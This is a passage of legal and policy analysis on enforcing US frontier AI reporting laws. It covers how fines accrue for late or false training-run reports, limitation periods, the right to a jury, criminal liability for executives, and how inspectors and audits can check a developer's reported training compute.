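The Court did not decide how to count willful failures, according to EY's *US Supreme Court reaches pro-filer position* (2023). The majority noted that Congress had tied some penalties for willful failures to individual accounts. An AI law could make the same distinction by counting violations per filing when a developer was careless and per training run when it deliberately hid runs.

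### One late report or 300 daily violations

California's SB 53 sets its maximum penalty "per violation" and has no clause that multiplies it by the length of a delay. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, "each day during which a violation continues constitutes a separate violation".

The table shows the hypothetical developer's fine under different ways of counting violations, at $1 million each. It assumes the law requires quarterly reports like those BIS proposed, and the developer cures every breach by filing on February 9. By then the April report is 300 days late, and the reports due in July, October and January are 209, 117 and 25 days late. The last column assumes a 20% chance of a sanction.

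| What the court counts | Violations | Maximum fine | Largest gain it could deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The late April report | 1 | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Each missed quarterly deadline | 4 | $4 million | $800,000 |
| Each day the April report is late | 300 | $300 million | $60 million |
| Each day each report is late | 651 | $651 million | about $130 million |

SB 53's wording supports a fine of $1 million or perhaps $4 million. The FRONTIER Act's wording supports $300 million and could be read to allow $651 million. A court might hesitate to impose the highest figure, because that would mean fining the developer up to four times a day for not reporting the same run. Congress could resolve this by specifying that missing a later deadline does not increase the fine if the deadline concerns a run the developer has already failed to report.

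The daily clause also leaves unclear how many violations can occur in a single day. The FRONTIER Act requires a public report on each new model, so a developer that released three models without reports would probably commit three violations a day. But a company files one registration statement for itself, and the fine of $10,000 "for each day of noncompliance" does not grow with the number of models.

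A more serious gap concerns false reports. A failure to report continues until the developer files the report, but a court could treat a false report as a violation that ends the day it is filed. On that reading, a developer that filed a false report would owe up to $1 million under the FRONTIER Act, while one that filed a true report 300 days late would owe up to $300 million, so the law would reward lying over reporting late. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) has the same weakness, since it multiplies fines for "a continuing violation" without defining one. Treating a false report as no report at all would solve the problem, because the days would keep accumulating until the developer corrected it.

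Sponsors still have time to fix this wording. As of September 17, 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### The five-year limit

Unless Congress provides otherwise, the federal government has five years from "the date when the claim first accrued" to seek a civil penalty (28 U.S.C. § 2462, quoted in Gibson Dunn 2013). Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the AI Incident Reporting Act sets its own limitation period, so this default would apply to both. State penalties follow state time limits.

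In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court decided when the five-year time limit for suing starts if the defendant has concealed the violation. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, accused two men of secretly letting one investor in a mutual fund use a trading strategy closed to others. The SEC sued in 2008, six years after the last of these trades, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2013). It argued that the five years should run from when it discovered the fraud, or could have with reasonable diligence. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that courts had applied this "discovery rule" when victims of fraud sued for compensation.

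The justices unanimously rejected the argument and held that the five years begin when the violation occurs. In a passage quoted in JURIST's *Supreme Court rules on securities fraud statute of limitations* (2013), Chief Justice Roberts explains that the discovery rule exists partly to protect victims who do not know they have been harmed. The SEC, by contrast, exists to look for fraud and has legal powers to do so. Roberts also doubted that courts could easily establish when a whole agency knew something.

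This reasoning fits an AI regulator less well, because the SEC can start from trading records, whereas an AI regulator may have no sign that a secret training run took place. But the decision rests first on the ordinary meaning of "accrued", so a court would almost certainly apply it to AI developers as well.

### A run discovered six years later

Suppose a developer was required to report a training run by April 15, 2028, and never did. The government discovers the run on April 15, 2034, and sues the same day.

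If the law imposes a one-time duty, the claim accrued when the deadline passed, and the government's time to bring it ran out in April 2033. The developer then owes nothing, even if its executives hid the run.

If each day without a report is a separate violation, each has its own five-year deadline for seeking a fine. The government can no longer seek a fine for the first 365 days, but it still can for the latest 1,826. That fine would be $1.826 billion at the FRONTIER Act's rate of $1 million a day, or $3.652 billion at the AI Incident Reporting Act's rate of $2 million.

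The developer's best defense would be that the violation ended when the training run did, because the BIS proposal covered only current and planned runs. On that argument, if training took six months, the last daily violation occurred in October 2028 and the claim expired in October 2033.

A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *United States v. Midwest Generation* (2013), a case about power plants that an earlier owner had modified without the permits required by the Clean Air Act. The Act has daily penalties, but the court held that the violation was complete when construction began and did not recur each day the plants operated. The Environmental Protection Agency also feared that a judge might find its whole claim against DuPont too old. A daily penalty clause is therefore not enough by itself, and the reporting law should also say that the duty to report continues until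 the developer files, even if the training run has ended.

Under a duty like that, the developer's maximum fine stops growing after five years, because each new day without a filing adds one violation while the oldest one expires. If the developer then files, the maximum falls by $1 million for each day the government waits to sue.

### Ways to give the government more time

*Gabelli* does not prevent Congress from writing a discovery rule into the law. Such a rule might give the government two years from discovery to sue, but no more than ten from the violation. In the example above, it could then sue until April 2036 even under a one-time duty. The developer would probably argue that officials had known earlier, perhaps from a news story or another agency's files. The law could limit such disputes by starting the two years on a documented event, such as the day the regulator opens a written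 inquiry.

A longer fixed period is simpler. In 2024 Congress extended the time limit for penalizing economic sanctions violations from five years to ten. With a ten-year limit, the government could still bring its claim in the example, but the amount it could recover would depend on how violations are counted. If the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, the government could seek up to $1 million for breach of a one-time duty, or up to $2.191 billion for breach of a daily duty over all 2,191 days.

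Congress could instead pause the clock while a developer conceals the breach, which lawyers call tolling. Suppose the developer said nothing until April 2031, when three of the five years had passed, and then falsely told the regulator that it had no unreported runs. If the clock stopped at the lie and restarted on discovery in April 2034, the government would have two years left. A developer that made an honest miscount would still get the ordinary limit. Congress would have to decide whether silence alone stops the clock. If it does, tolling becomes a discovery rule for every unreported run, but requiring an active lie would protect executives who say nothing.

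Regular certification would largely remove that difficulty. Every frontier developer would certify each quarter that it had reported all its past runs, so a developer that kept a run secret would have to lie. Each false certification would be a new violation with its own five-year limitations period. In the example, the government could still act on the 20 most recent false certifications. At up to $1 million each, the fines could total $20 million, far less than under a daily duty but far more than under a one-time duty whose limitations period had expired.

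These changes don't help if the developer has lawfully deleted the evidence. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to keep each compliance audit for as long as it deploys a model, plus five years. It would have to keep information redacted from its public reports, and the records behind outside risk assessments, for a minimum of only five years. The bill doesn't require developers to keep logs of the compute they used, and the AI Incident Reporting Act sets no retention period. Five years is too short even for the default limit, because a developer could delete its records on the last day the government could sue. With a ten-year limit, the law should require developers to keep compute logs for perhaps 12 years. Storing them would cost little because they are tiny compared with the models they describe.

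### The case against unlimited accrual

A fine that grows every day without limit would depend more on how quickly officials found the breach than on how serious it was. Suppose the run was harmless and the developer failed to report it because an engineer miscounted. After six years, the company would still face a maximum fine of $1.826 billion, nearly twice what it spent on compute for the run.

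Each day a report is late adds the same amount to the fine, even after the model has been on sale for four years, when another day's delay does the government almost no further harm. This mismatch between fine and harm strengthens a developer's argument that the total is an excessive fine under the Eighth Amendment.

Letting fines grow without limit can also weaken enforcement. An agency that suspects a violation could add $365 million to its claim by waiting a year, while the model it should be examining remains in use. A company that finds its own mistake after three years would face a fine of up to $1.1 billion if it came forward, so its lawyers might advise it to stay silent and hope the mistake isn't discovered.

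Time limits also spare defendants from answering old accusations after witnesses have left and memories have faded. In *Gabelli*, Roberts quoted an 1805 opinion by Chief Justice John Marshall, who thought that letting the government sue for penalties "at any distance of time" would be repugnant to American law. The Cato Institute, which filed a brief for the defendants, welcomed the decision as a victory for fairness.

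These objections are strongest when the breach was careless. A deliberate offender knows the facts, can end the violation any day by filing, and should not gain from concealing the breach successfully. Congress could limit daily fines for careless breaches to 180 days and let fines for deliberate ones build up over the full limitation period. At the FRONTIER Act's rate, the maximum for a careless breach would then be $180 million. The European Union avoids the problem by basing its maximum fine on revenue rather than the length of the breach.

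### Who has the power to impose the fine

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in suits "at common law" over more than $20. Many federal agencies nevertheless impose fines through their own officials, with only limited court review. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not do this for securities fraud.

Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* divides the Court's test into two steps. A court first asks whether the case resembles one that a jury would traditionally have heard, then whether it falls within an exception for "public rights", a loosely defined category that includes immigration and tax collection. Fines weigh heavily in the first step because they punish, and courts with juries traditionally handled punishment. The SEC's claim also closely resembled an ordinary fraud lawsuit. Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that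 the decision could threaten more than 200 laws that let agencies impose fines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026).

On June 4, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court approved a different procedure by eight votes to one in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. Both companies paid and then argued that they should have had a jury. Roberts rejected this argument because the companies had never been obliged to pay. If a company ignores an FCC fine, it owes no interest or late penalty, and the agency cannot seize its property or hold the unpaid fine against it in other proceedings. To collect, the Justice Department has to sue within five years of the order and prove the whole case again to a jury, which gives no weight to the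 FCC's findings.

The SEC's fines were binding immediately. The agency could take the money from people's wages or tax refunds, and if it sued to collect, no jury would reconsider whether the person had broken the law.

### The two House bills after these rulings

The AI Incident Reporting Act falls between these two procedures. The Secretary of Commerce could "assess" a fine after offering the developer a hearing, and could ask the Attorney General to sue if the developer did not pay. The bill does not specify whether a jury could then hear the whole case afresh, as in the FCC's procedure, or whether a judge could decide only if the fine was unpaid, which would make the procedure much like the one in *Jarkesy*.

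Even on the stricter reading, the government could argue that a late report is nothing like fraud. Congress would be creating a new duty to report AI incidents, and in the past the Court has let agencies decide cases under new rules with no counterpart in traditional law. That argument is much weaker for a false report, which resembles the kind of fraud that juries have long judged. The same clause might therefore be constitutional when applied to late reports but not when applied to false ones.

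The Supreme Court may soon clarify how far the exception for public rights extends. On November 10, 2026, it heard *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards*, a case about the department's order that a New Jersey farm pay more than $550,000 over its treatment of temporary foreign workers (NJTODAY.NEWS, *South Jersey family farm takes fight with Labor Department to Supreme Court*, 2026). The justices seemed divided (NPR, *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine*, 2026). If the department wins, the ruling might rest on the government's special power over immigration, and such a ruling would do little to help an AI regulator.

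Congress could act before the decision by copying the FCC's procedure, adding a sentence to the bill that guarantees a fresh jury trial before the developer has to pay. The Congressional Research Service suggests also ruling out interest, penalties for nonpayment and any use of the unpaid fine against the company elsewhere. The law could instead let the developer choose between the agency's hearing and a court. A company with a simple late filing might prefer the hearing because it is cheaper and attracts less attention.

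The FRONTIER Act avoids the difficulty because Commerce would not impose the fines itself. The Attorney General would have to sue for them from the start, and the developer could demand a jury. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), the jury would decide whether the developer broke the law, but a judge could set the amount. For a report 300 days late, the judge could choose any sum up to $300 million.

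Both routes make it less certain that a developer will pay. Suppose officials discover 40% of breaches, Commerce assesses a fine in 90% of those cases, the Justice Department sues in 70% of the cases Commerce refers, and the government wins 80% of its suits. If developers never pay voluntarily, the chance of a sanction is 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 20%. If the Justice Department sued in only half of the referred cases, the chance would fall to 14.4%, and the fine needed to deter a $40 million gain would rise from about $200 million to $278 million. A rich developer has a strong incentive to make the government go to trial, and the Congressional Research Service expects more companies to refuse payment now that they know FCC orders don't bind them.

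Prosecutors may decline a case because they lack staff, doubt the evidence or have other priorities. The FRONTIER Act partly makes up for this. State attorneys general who have opted in to receive incident reports could sue for the same fines, though a federal suit over the same violation would take precedence. Congress could also let the regulator sue on its own, so that the officials who understand compute records could take a case to a jury without first persuading another department.

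## Criminal liability for false or withheld reports

A criminal case can send executives who hid a training run to prison, rather than only fining their company. But it is harder to win than a civil case, because the government has to prove beyond reasonable doubt what the executives knew.

Suppose a developer tells BIS that a run used 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below the reporting threshold, when it used 1.3 × 10^26, which is above it. The figure is an honest error if an engineer followed a sound procedure but lost some logs, a careless statement if a manager signed it without checking, and a knowing falsehood if an executive had seen the true total. An executive who knows that a report is due and sends nothing commits a willful failure to file. Federal criminal law generally leaves errors and carelessness in reporting to civil penalties, and it punishes knowing falsehoods more severely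 than willful failures to file.

### Lying to a federal agency

Section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes lying to the federal government a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The Justice Department's *Criminal Tax Manual* gives the maximum fine as $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for a company, or twice the gain or loss if that is more. For the hypothetical developer, $500,000 is about five minutes of revenue, so the prison term is a greater threat than the fine. Prosecutors use the section regularly. TRAC's *18 USC Sec. 1001* lists 218 prosecutions and 190 convictions in fiscal year 2026, apparently up to March.

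The government must prove that the defendant knowingly and willfully made a false and material statement about a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. An emailed quarterly filing and a remark to an official by telephone both count as statements, even if they are not made under oath.

If the developer used 9 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and 4 × 10^25 on fine-tuning, it could argue that its figure was not false because it truthfully reported one run. Courts accept this defense only when a statement is indisputably true. If the statement is true on one reading of the question and false on another, a jury can decide which reading the developer had in mind.

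A statement is material if it could influence the agency's decision, even if no official read or believed it. A figure that moves a run below the threshold easily meets this test, because it could lead BIS to ask no questions. Reporting 1.4 × 10^26 operations as 1.3 × 10^26 might not be material, since the developer would have to answer the same questions either way.

Federal appeals courts disagree about what "willfully" means here. Some require only that the speaker knew the statement was false. Others, and the Justice Department, also require that the speaker knew in a general sense that the conduct was unlawful. An honest miscount or mere carelessness meets neither test. But several courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so an executive who told engineers never to show him the total could still be guilty.

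If the agency has a legal basis for its question, a developer cannot defend a lie by arguing that the question was invalid. Sincere doubts about the Defense Production Act's reach might excuse a developer's failure to file, but they would not excuse a false report. In *Bryson v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a citizen may refuse to answer or answer honestly, but may not knowingly lie.

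Section 1001 covers lies to state agencies only when federal money or supervision brings the matter within federal jurisdiction, as when someone lies to a state welfare office that receives federal funds. A developer that lied to California about its safety framework would usually be liable only under state law.

Critics object that the offense is too broad, because a single false sentence can be a felony even if unsworn, and one witness can be enough to prove it. In 1998 Justice Ginsburg warned that the offense lets investigators manufacture crimes by asking questions whose answers they already know. That danger is greatest in a surprise interview and smaller for a written filing that a developer has 30 days to prepare with its lawyers.

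### Cruise's incomplete crash report

On October 2, 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car dragged her more than 20 feet while trying to pull over. The next morning, Cruise employees tried to show NHTSA a video of the crash, but the part with the dragging did not play. That afternoon, the company filed a written report that left out the dragging. It gave NHTSA the full video that day but did not correct the report, and it left out the dragging again in another report ten days after the crash.

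Prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This offense is different from section 1001, and its wording matches section 1519, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors could bring the charge even though NHTSA already had the video. A developer that left one training run out of an otherwise accurate filing could face a similar charge, even if officials could have found the run in other documents.

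In November 2024 Cruise admitted the charge and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. It also entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which the government does not pursue the charge if the company meets the terms. These required Cruise to cooperate, set up a safety compliance program and report on it every year. Prosecutors gave the company credit for investigating itself, publishing the findings and parting with the employees responsible.

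Cruise separately paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million and amended four earlier crash reports to add missing details, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. California's utilities commission fined it $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million. Other consequences were heavier. The company lost its state permit, its chief executive resigned, it fired nine executives, and it paid the victim at least $8 million, according to Claims Journal's *GM Self-Driving Unit Cruise Admits to Submitting False Report, Will Pay Fine* (2024). Prosecutors criminally charged only the company.

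### Why silence needs its own offense

A developer that files nothing has made no false statement. Section 1001 also covers concealment, but only by a "trick, scheme, or device", and only if the defendant had a legal duty to disclose the fact. If Congress created a duty to report training runs, a developer that rented chips through shell companies to hide a run might be guilty of concealment, but one that simply let the deadline pass probably would not be.

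A reporting law needs its own offense for willfully failing to file. The Defense Production Act's version carries at most one year in prison, while lying carries up to five, so an executive who wanted to hide a training run would risk less prison time by not filing than by filing a false report. Requiring quarterly certification would remove that option and give the government more time to sue.

Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, failing to report a dangerous product defect can be a crime. Companies, and their directors and officers personally, must immediately tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Charley Loh and Simon Chu were part owners and senior executives of Gree USA, which sold dehumidifiers made by a Chinese company. By September 2012 they knew that the machines could catch fire, but they kept selling them and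 did not report the problem for at least six months. Recall notices linked the wider group of Gree dehumidifiers to more than 450 fires.

In November 2023 a jury convicted Loh and Chu of conspiring to defraud the CPSC and of failing to report, but acquitted them of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department. In June 2025 a judge sentenced Loh to 40 months in prison and a $12,000 fine, and Chu to 38 months and $5,000. The Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* records that Gree USA had pleaded guilty and paid a $500,000 fine as part of a $91 million settlement with three Gree companies. Both men appealed, according to Cooley's *First-Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025).

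Prosecutors asked for up to ten years in prison, while the defense wanted probation. Courthouse News also reports the objection that this was "two-tiered justice" because the Chinese parent company avoided prosecution. Almost 13 years passed between the executives' failure to report and their sentences.

In April 2026 a court fined Royal Sovereign $8 million for willfully failing to report dangerous air conditioners and ordered it to pay victims $395,786, according to Peters & Peters' *Royal Sovereign International Inc. fined for wilfully failing to report* (2026). The company had sold more than 33,000 units. Retail Consumer Products Law's *Criminal Sentencing in Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026) links them to more than 40 fires and one death. The fine was about $240 a unit, compared with the $16 a car that General Motors paid over its ignition switches.

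### How a company can know something

Under federal law, a company generally commits a crime if an employee commits it while doing the company's work and at least partly for its benefit. This rule is difficult to apply when each employee knows only some of the relevant facts. At a large developer, one engineer may know the compute used for pretraining, another the compute used for fine-tuning, and a lawyer the reporting threshold and deadline, so perhaps nobody knows that a report is due.

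In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew when deciding what the bank knew. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 within 15 days. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than $10,000 by handing a teller several checks at once, each for less than that amount. The bank reported none of the withdrawals until May 1985, after it received a grand jury subpoena.

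The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew through their work. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers. The bank objected that the instruction let the jury convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The appeals court replied that large companies divide information among employees and should not escape liability just because no single employee understood all of it.

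A conviction required a willful failure to report as well as knowledge. The jury could find willfulness if an employee had acted willfully or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duty. There was evidence of both. A former teller testified that a head teller had knowingly failed to report one withdrawal because McDonough was "a good customer". An internal memo had told branches to report this kind of transaction.

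Some of the bank's employees knew so much that its case is weaker support for convicting a company whose employees each knew only an innocent fragment. In 2010 another federal appeals court refused to let the government prove a contractor's knowledge of false claims by combining such fragments. A prosecutor would have a better case against an AI developer that never assigned anyone to add up its compute, or that ignored an engineer's warning. Conduct after the reporting deadline can also help the prosecution. The jury in the bank's case could consider that the bank did very little for nine months after it learned that McDonough was under investigation.

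The bank also argued that the rule had not given it fair warning. It lost because the rule defined a transaction as a physical transfer of cash, regardless of how many checks the customer used. Courts had ruled for defendants when customers spread withdrawals over several visits or banks, and the Treasury amended its rule to make banks add up each customer's transactions for the day. The FRONTIER Act would similarly count all the compute that goes into one model.

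### Making officers responsible

Officers are guilty if they take part in a crime or help someone else commit it. Under the Park doctrine, they can also be guilty of a violation they did not intend, if their position gave them the authority to prevent or correct it and they failed to do so. They can defend themselves by showing that they were powerless to prevent it. John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees, was fined $250 over rodents in a food warehouse, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Park* (1975).

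The responsible corporate officer doctrine comes from food and drug law, which makes some violations crimes without proof of intent. It would not help prosecutors who have to prove willfulness under the Defense Production Act or section 1001. Congress could create a similar offense for training runs, but the justification would be weaker, because a missing report does not injure people as contaminated food can. Imprisoning people for violations they did not know about is also hard to defend. In 2016 a divided appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg-company executives who had not known that their eggs carried salmonella.

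When an officer signs a certification, liability depends on what the officer knew. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company must certify its financial reports. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and doing so willfully carries up to 20 years and $5 million. For training runs, the chief executive and the head of compute could certify that they had reviewed the logs, that the totals included fine-tuning, and that they knew of no unreported run.

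The signature makes it harder for the signer to claim that someone else was responsible, but it does not prove that the signer knew the report was false. Richard Scrushy, former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under the certification law. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty and testified against him. Executives can also treat certification as a formality, collecting signatures from their subordinates and then blaming them. A law can limit this by requiring signers to keep a record of what they checked.

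### Good faith in the AI laws

California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that are both reasonable under the circumstances and made in good faith. A sincere but careless statement can therefore still bring a civil penalty under section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code.

The FRONTIER Act has almost the same exception, but its ban applies only to statements in a model's release report that the developer knows are inaccurate or misleading. The ban already excludes careless statements, so the exception matters mainly for simplifications that the developer knows are inexact, such as a rounded figure. The U.S. House of Representatives text is stricter about the reports that very large developers must file after an outside assessment. It punishes material misrepresentations and omissions in those reports whether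 or not the developer knew about them.

The table treats each law or bill as if it covered the report on training compute. For SB 53, it uses the rules on false statements, and for the FRONTIER Act, it uses the rules on release reports.

| Conduct | Section 1001 | Defense Production Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error after a reasonable check | No offense | No offense | No penalty | No penalty |
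| Careless false figure | No offense | No offense | Up to $1 million | No penalty |
| Knowing falsehood | Up to five years in prison | Up to one year in prison | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Willful failure to file | No offense by itself | Up to one year in prison | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million a day |

The FRONTIER Act punishes a false registration only with a civil penalty of $10,000 a day. The registration covers the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, so a lie in it would not necessarily hide a training run. The bill's only crime is willfully defying an emergency order. But developers would file their registrations with the Commerce Department, so section 1001 should apply to knowing lies in them. According to the Justice Department's manual, prosecutors can use that section even when a more specific criminal law also applies, and a civil penalty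 should not stop them either. A company that deliberately never registered would have told no lie, so it would owe only the daily fine. If Congress wants to deter executives from hiding a company from the regulator, it should make willful failure to register a crime.

### Whether personal liability deters

Criminal liability can punish managers personally, while a company fine largely spares them. Suppose an executive would get a $5 million bonus for releasing a model early by hiding a training run, and would accept 40 months in prison only for at least $50 million. At a 20% chance of prison, the expected cost of hiding the run is $10 million, twice the bonus. At 10% the expected cost equals the bonus, and at 5% the executive gains by hiding the run. The threat of prison therefore deters executives only if prosecutors can find the run and prove who knew about it.

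That proof was easier to get against Loh and Chu, who owned part of a small company and ran it themselves, than it would be at a developer with thousands of employees. After the verdicts, CPSC's *Historic Criminal Verdicts Against Executives for Failing to Report Fire Hazards* (2023) put executives "on notice", but the effect on reporting is unknown because nobody can count the defects that companies still hide. Wider research on corporate crime has found no reliable effect from punitive sanctions alone. The main argument for personal liability is that a company cannot serve a prison term for its executives.

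The main risk is that executives who fear prosecution will send reports that are accurate but useless. A lawyer could replace a compute figure with a wide range, fill a security plan with disclaimers, or advise the chief executive not to ask what a new model can do. Park-style liability, which does not require knowledge of the violation, would make this worse because even a careful officer could not be sure of avoiding prosecution. Limiting crimes to knowingly false reports and willful failures to report would protect people who make honest mistakes, but it would give executives a reason to stay ignorant. The certification should therefore require them to check the logs.

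Developers can also report facts and judgments separately. An officer can verify and sign for a run's chip-hours, start date and total operations. An estimate of whether the model could help someone build a weapon is a judgment, and officials will learn more from it if its author risks prison only for saying something they don't believe.

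## Subpoenas, inspections and audits

To prove that a developer understated its training compute, officials need records that the developer holds. They can demand these records with a subpoena. In an inspection, officials enter a data center or office and examine what is there. In an audit, an outside firm examines the records and writes a report. The developer usually chooses and pays this firm.

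Officials can subpoena only what they know to ask for, whereas an inspection can uncover a cluster that nobody had mentioned. In an audit, specialists can spend months investigating, which few agencies have the staff to do.

### Demands for documents

The Supreme Court set the test for agency demands for information in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to report on how they were complying with an earlier order, and the companies called this a fishing expedition. The Court upheld the demand, holding that an agency may require information if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency needs no evidence of a violation and can investigate "just because it wants assurance" that a company is obeying the law.

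*Morton Salt* concerned compulsory reports, so it supports both a duty to report training runs and subpoenas to check the reports. A developer would struggle to resist a subpoena for one cluster's job records from January to June. It would have a better case against a demand for every document about AI training, which could cover most of the company's files.

A subpoena's main weakness is delay. If a developer refuses to comply, the agency must ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the developer can raise its objections there before handing anything over. A four-month dispute would outlast a 75-day training run. The law should therefore require the developer to preserve its records from the day the subpoena arrives.

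### Inspections and warrants

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm turned away a workplace-safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court ruled for the owner, but said the agency could get a warrant without suspecting a violation if it chose the business under a general enforcement plan based on neutral criteria. An AI regulator would have at most about 15 companies to cover, so it could meet that standard by inspecting each of them once a year in random order.

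"Closely regulated" industries are an exception. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court allowed the search and set three conditions for inspecting such a business without a warrant:

- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to the regulatory scheme.
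- The law must substitute for a warrant by telling owners what to expect and limiting the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand. A hotelkeeper who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Court held, by five votes to four, that hotelkeepers must have a chance to put their objections to a neutral decision-maker before facing punishment. It added that police who feared tampering could guard the register until a hearing.

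### Whether frontier AI is closely regulated

In *Patel*, the Court noted that it had put only four industries in this class: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because nothing inherent in running one poses a clear and significant risk to the public.

The government could argue that frontier AI poses such a risk and that Congress would be regulating it for that reason. The industry's newness would not by itself defeat that argument. In a 1981 case on mine inspections, the Court said it would be absurd if a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never be inspected without a warrant merely because its regulation was recent. A developer that registers, submits to audits and reports its incidents under a federal law would also struggle to argue that it did not expect inspections.

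Developers have the stronger argument for now, because current law regulates them lightly. If a single new statute were enough to make an industry closely regulated, Congress could avoid the warrant requirement whenever it liked, and *Patel* warned against reading the exception so broadly that it displaces the rule. The government would also have to show that warrantless inspections were necessary. A developer can't move 40,000 chips overnight. It can delete a log in seconds, but a judge can issue a warrant without telling the company in advance.

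A court today would probably side with developers who objected to warrantless inspections, but it might not if Congress passed a detailed safety law. Congress has little to gain from testing this in court. If a law provides for warrants and lets inspectors secure the logs while a judge hears objections, inspections would keep most of their surprise and years of litigation would be avoided.

### Checking a compute figure

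In the earlier example, a developer reports 9 × 10^25 operations for a run that used 1.3 × 10^26. An inspector could check the report in five steps.

1. Count the chips. Purchase records, serial numbers and a walk through the data center show that the run had 40,000 chips, each with a theoretical maximum of 10^15 operations per second.
2. Establish how long they ran. The scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, recorded 75 days, or 6.48 million seconds.
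3. Multiply to find the ceiling. 40,000 × 10^15 × 6.48 × 10^6 is about 2.6 × 10^26 operations.
4. Adjust for utilization, the share of the theoretical maximum that the chips actually achieved. At 40%, the total is about 1.04 × 10^26.
5. Compare the result with the bills. The run took 72 million chip-hours, which would cost $144 million at $2 an hour. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the site drew 60 megawatts and used 108 million kilowatt-hours.

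The largest error comes from utilization. At 30% to 50% utilization, the total ranges from 7.8 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^26. If 5% of the chips were idle spares and breakdowns took up 10% of the time, the low end falls to 6.6 × 10^25. The false figure implies utilization of about 35% and the true one about 50%, so both lie within this range. An inspector who knew the exact chips and dates still could not tell whether the developer had lied. A mistake about number format would be worse, because many chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

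Electricity bills can't establish how much computing a cluster did, because chips that are waiting for data still draw a good deal of power. Ansari adds that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

An inspector can use the training logs to determine how many operations a run used. For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the fragments of text that the model processes in training. A model with 500 billion parameters would reach 9 × 10^25 operations after 30 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10^26 after about 43 trillion. The logs record progress step by step, and the inspector can compare them with saved copies of the model and the scheduler's records. To deceive the inspector,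 a developer would have to alter all of these consistently.

An honest developer's count of operations could still differ from the inspector's. To save memory, some training software calculates certain intermediate results twice, which can increase the number of operations the chips perform by as much as a third. That would raise a count of 9 × 10^25 operations to 1.2 × 10^26, so the law has to specify whether repeated operations count.

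In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. A regulator that relied on public estimates might have accused Anthropic of hiding runs that were below the reporting threshold. But a developer that had hidden a run could also blame a bad estimate, and officials could not refute that without access to its logs.

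Checking declared runs doesn't reveal undeclared ones, so an inspector also has to account for every chip-hour at the site. A cluster of 100,000 chips provides 876 million chip-hours a year. If the scheduler's records account for 90% of them, the other 10% could have supplied about 1.26 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilization, enough for an undeclared run above the threshold. Software can help to identify what the chips were doing. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, though nobody has systematically tested them against a company that disguises its work. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs, a classifier that misclassified 5% of training runs and 5% of other jobs would catch 95 of the runs and wrongly flag 495 other jobs.

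Inspectors could eventually get operation counts from the chips themselves. Nvidia's H100 already has operation counters, according to Ansari, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, not to withstand tampering. Tamper-resistant meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Until then, inspectors will depend on logs that the developer writes.

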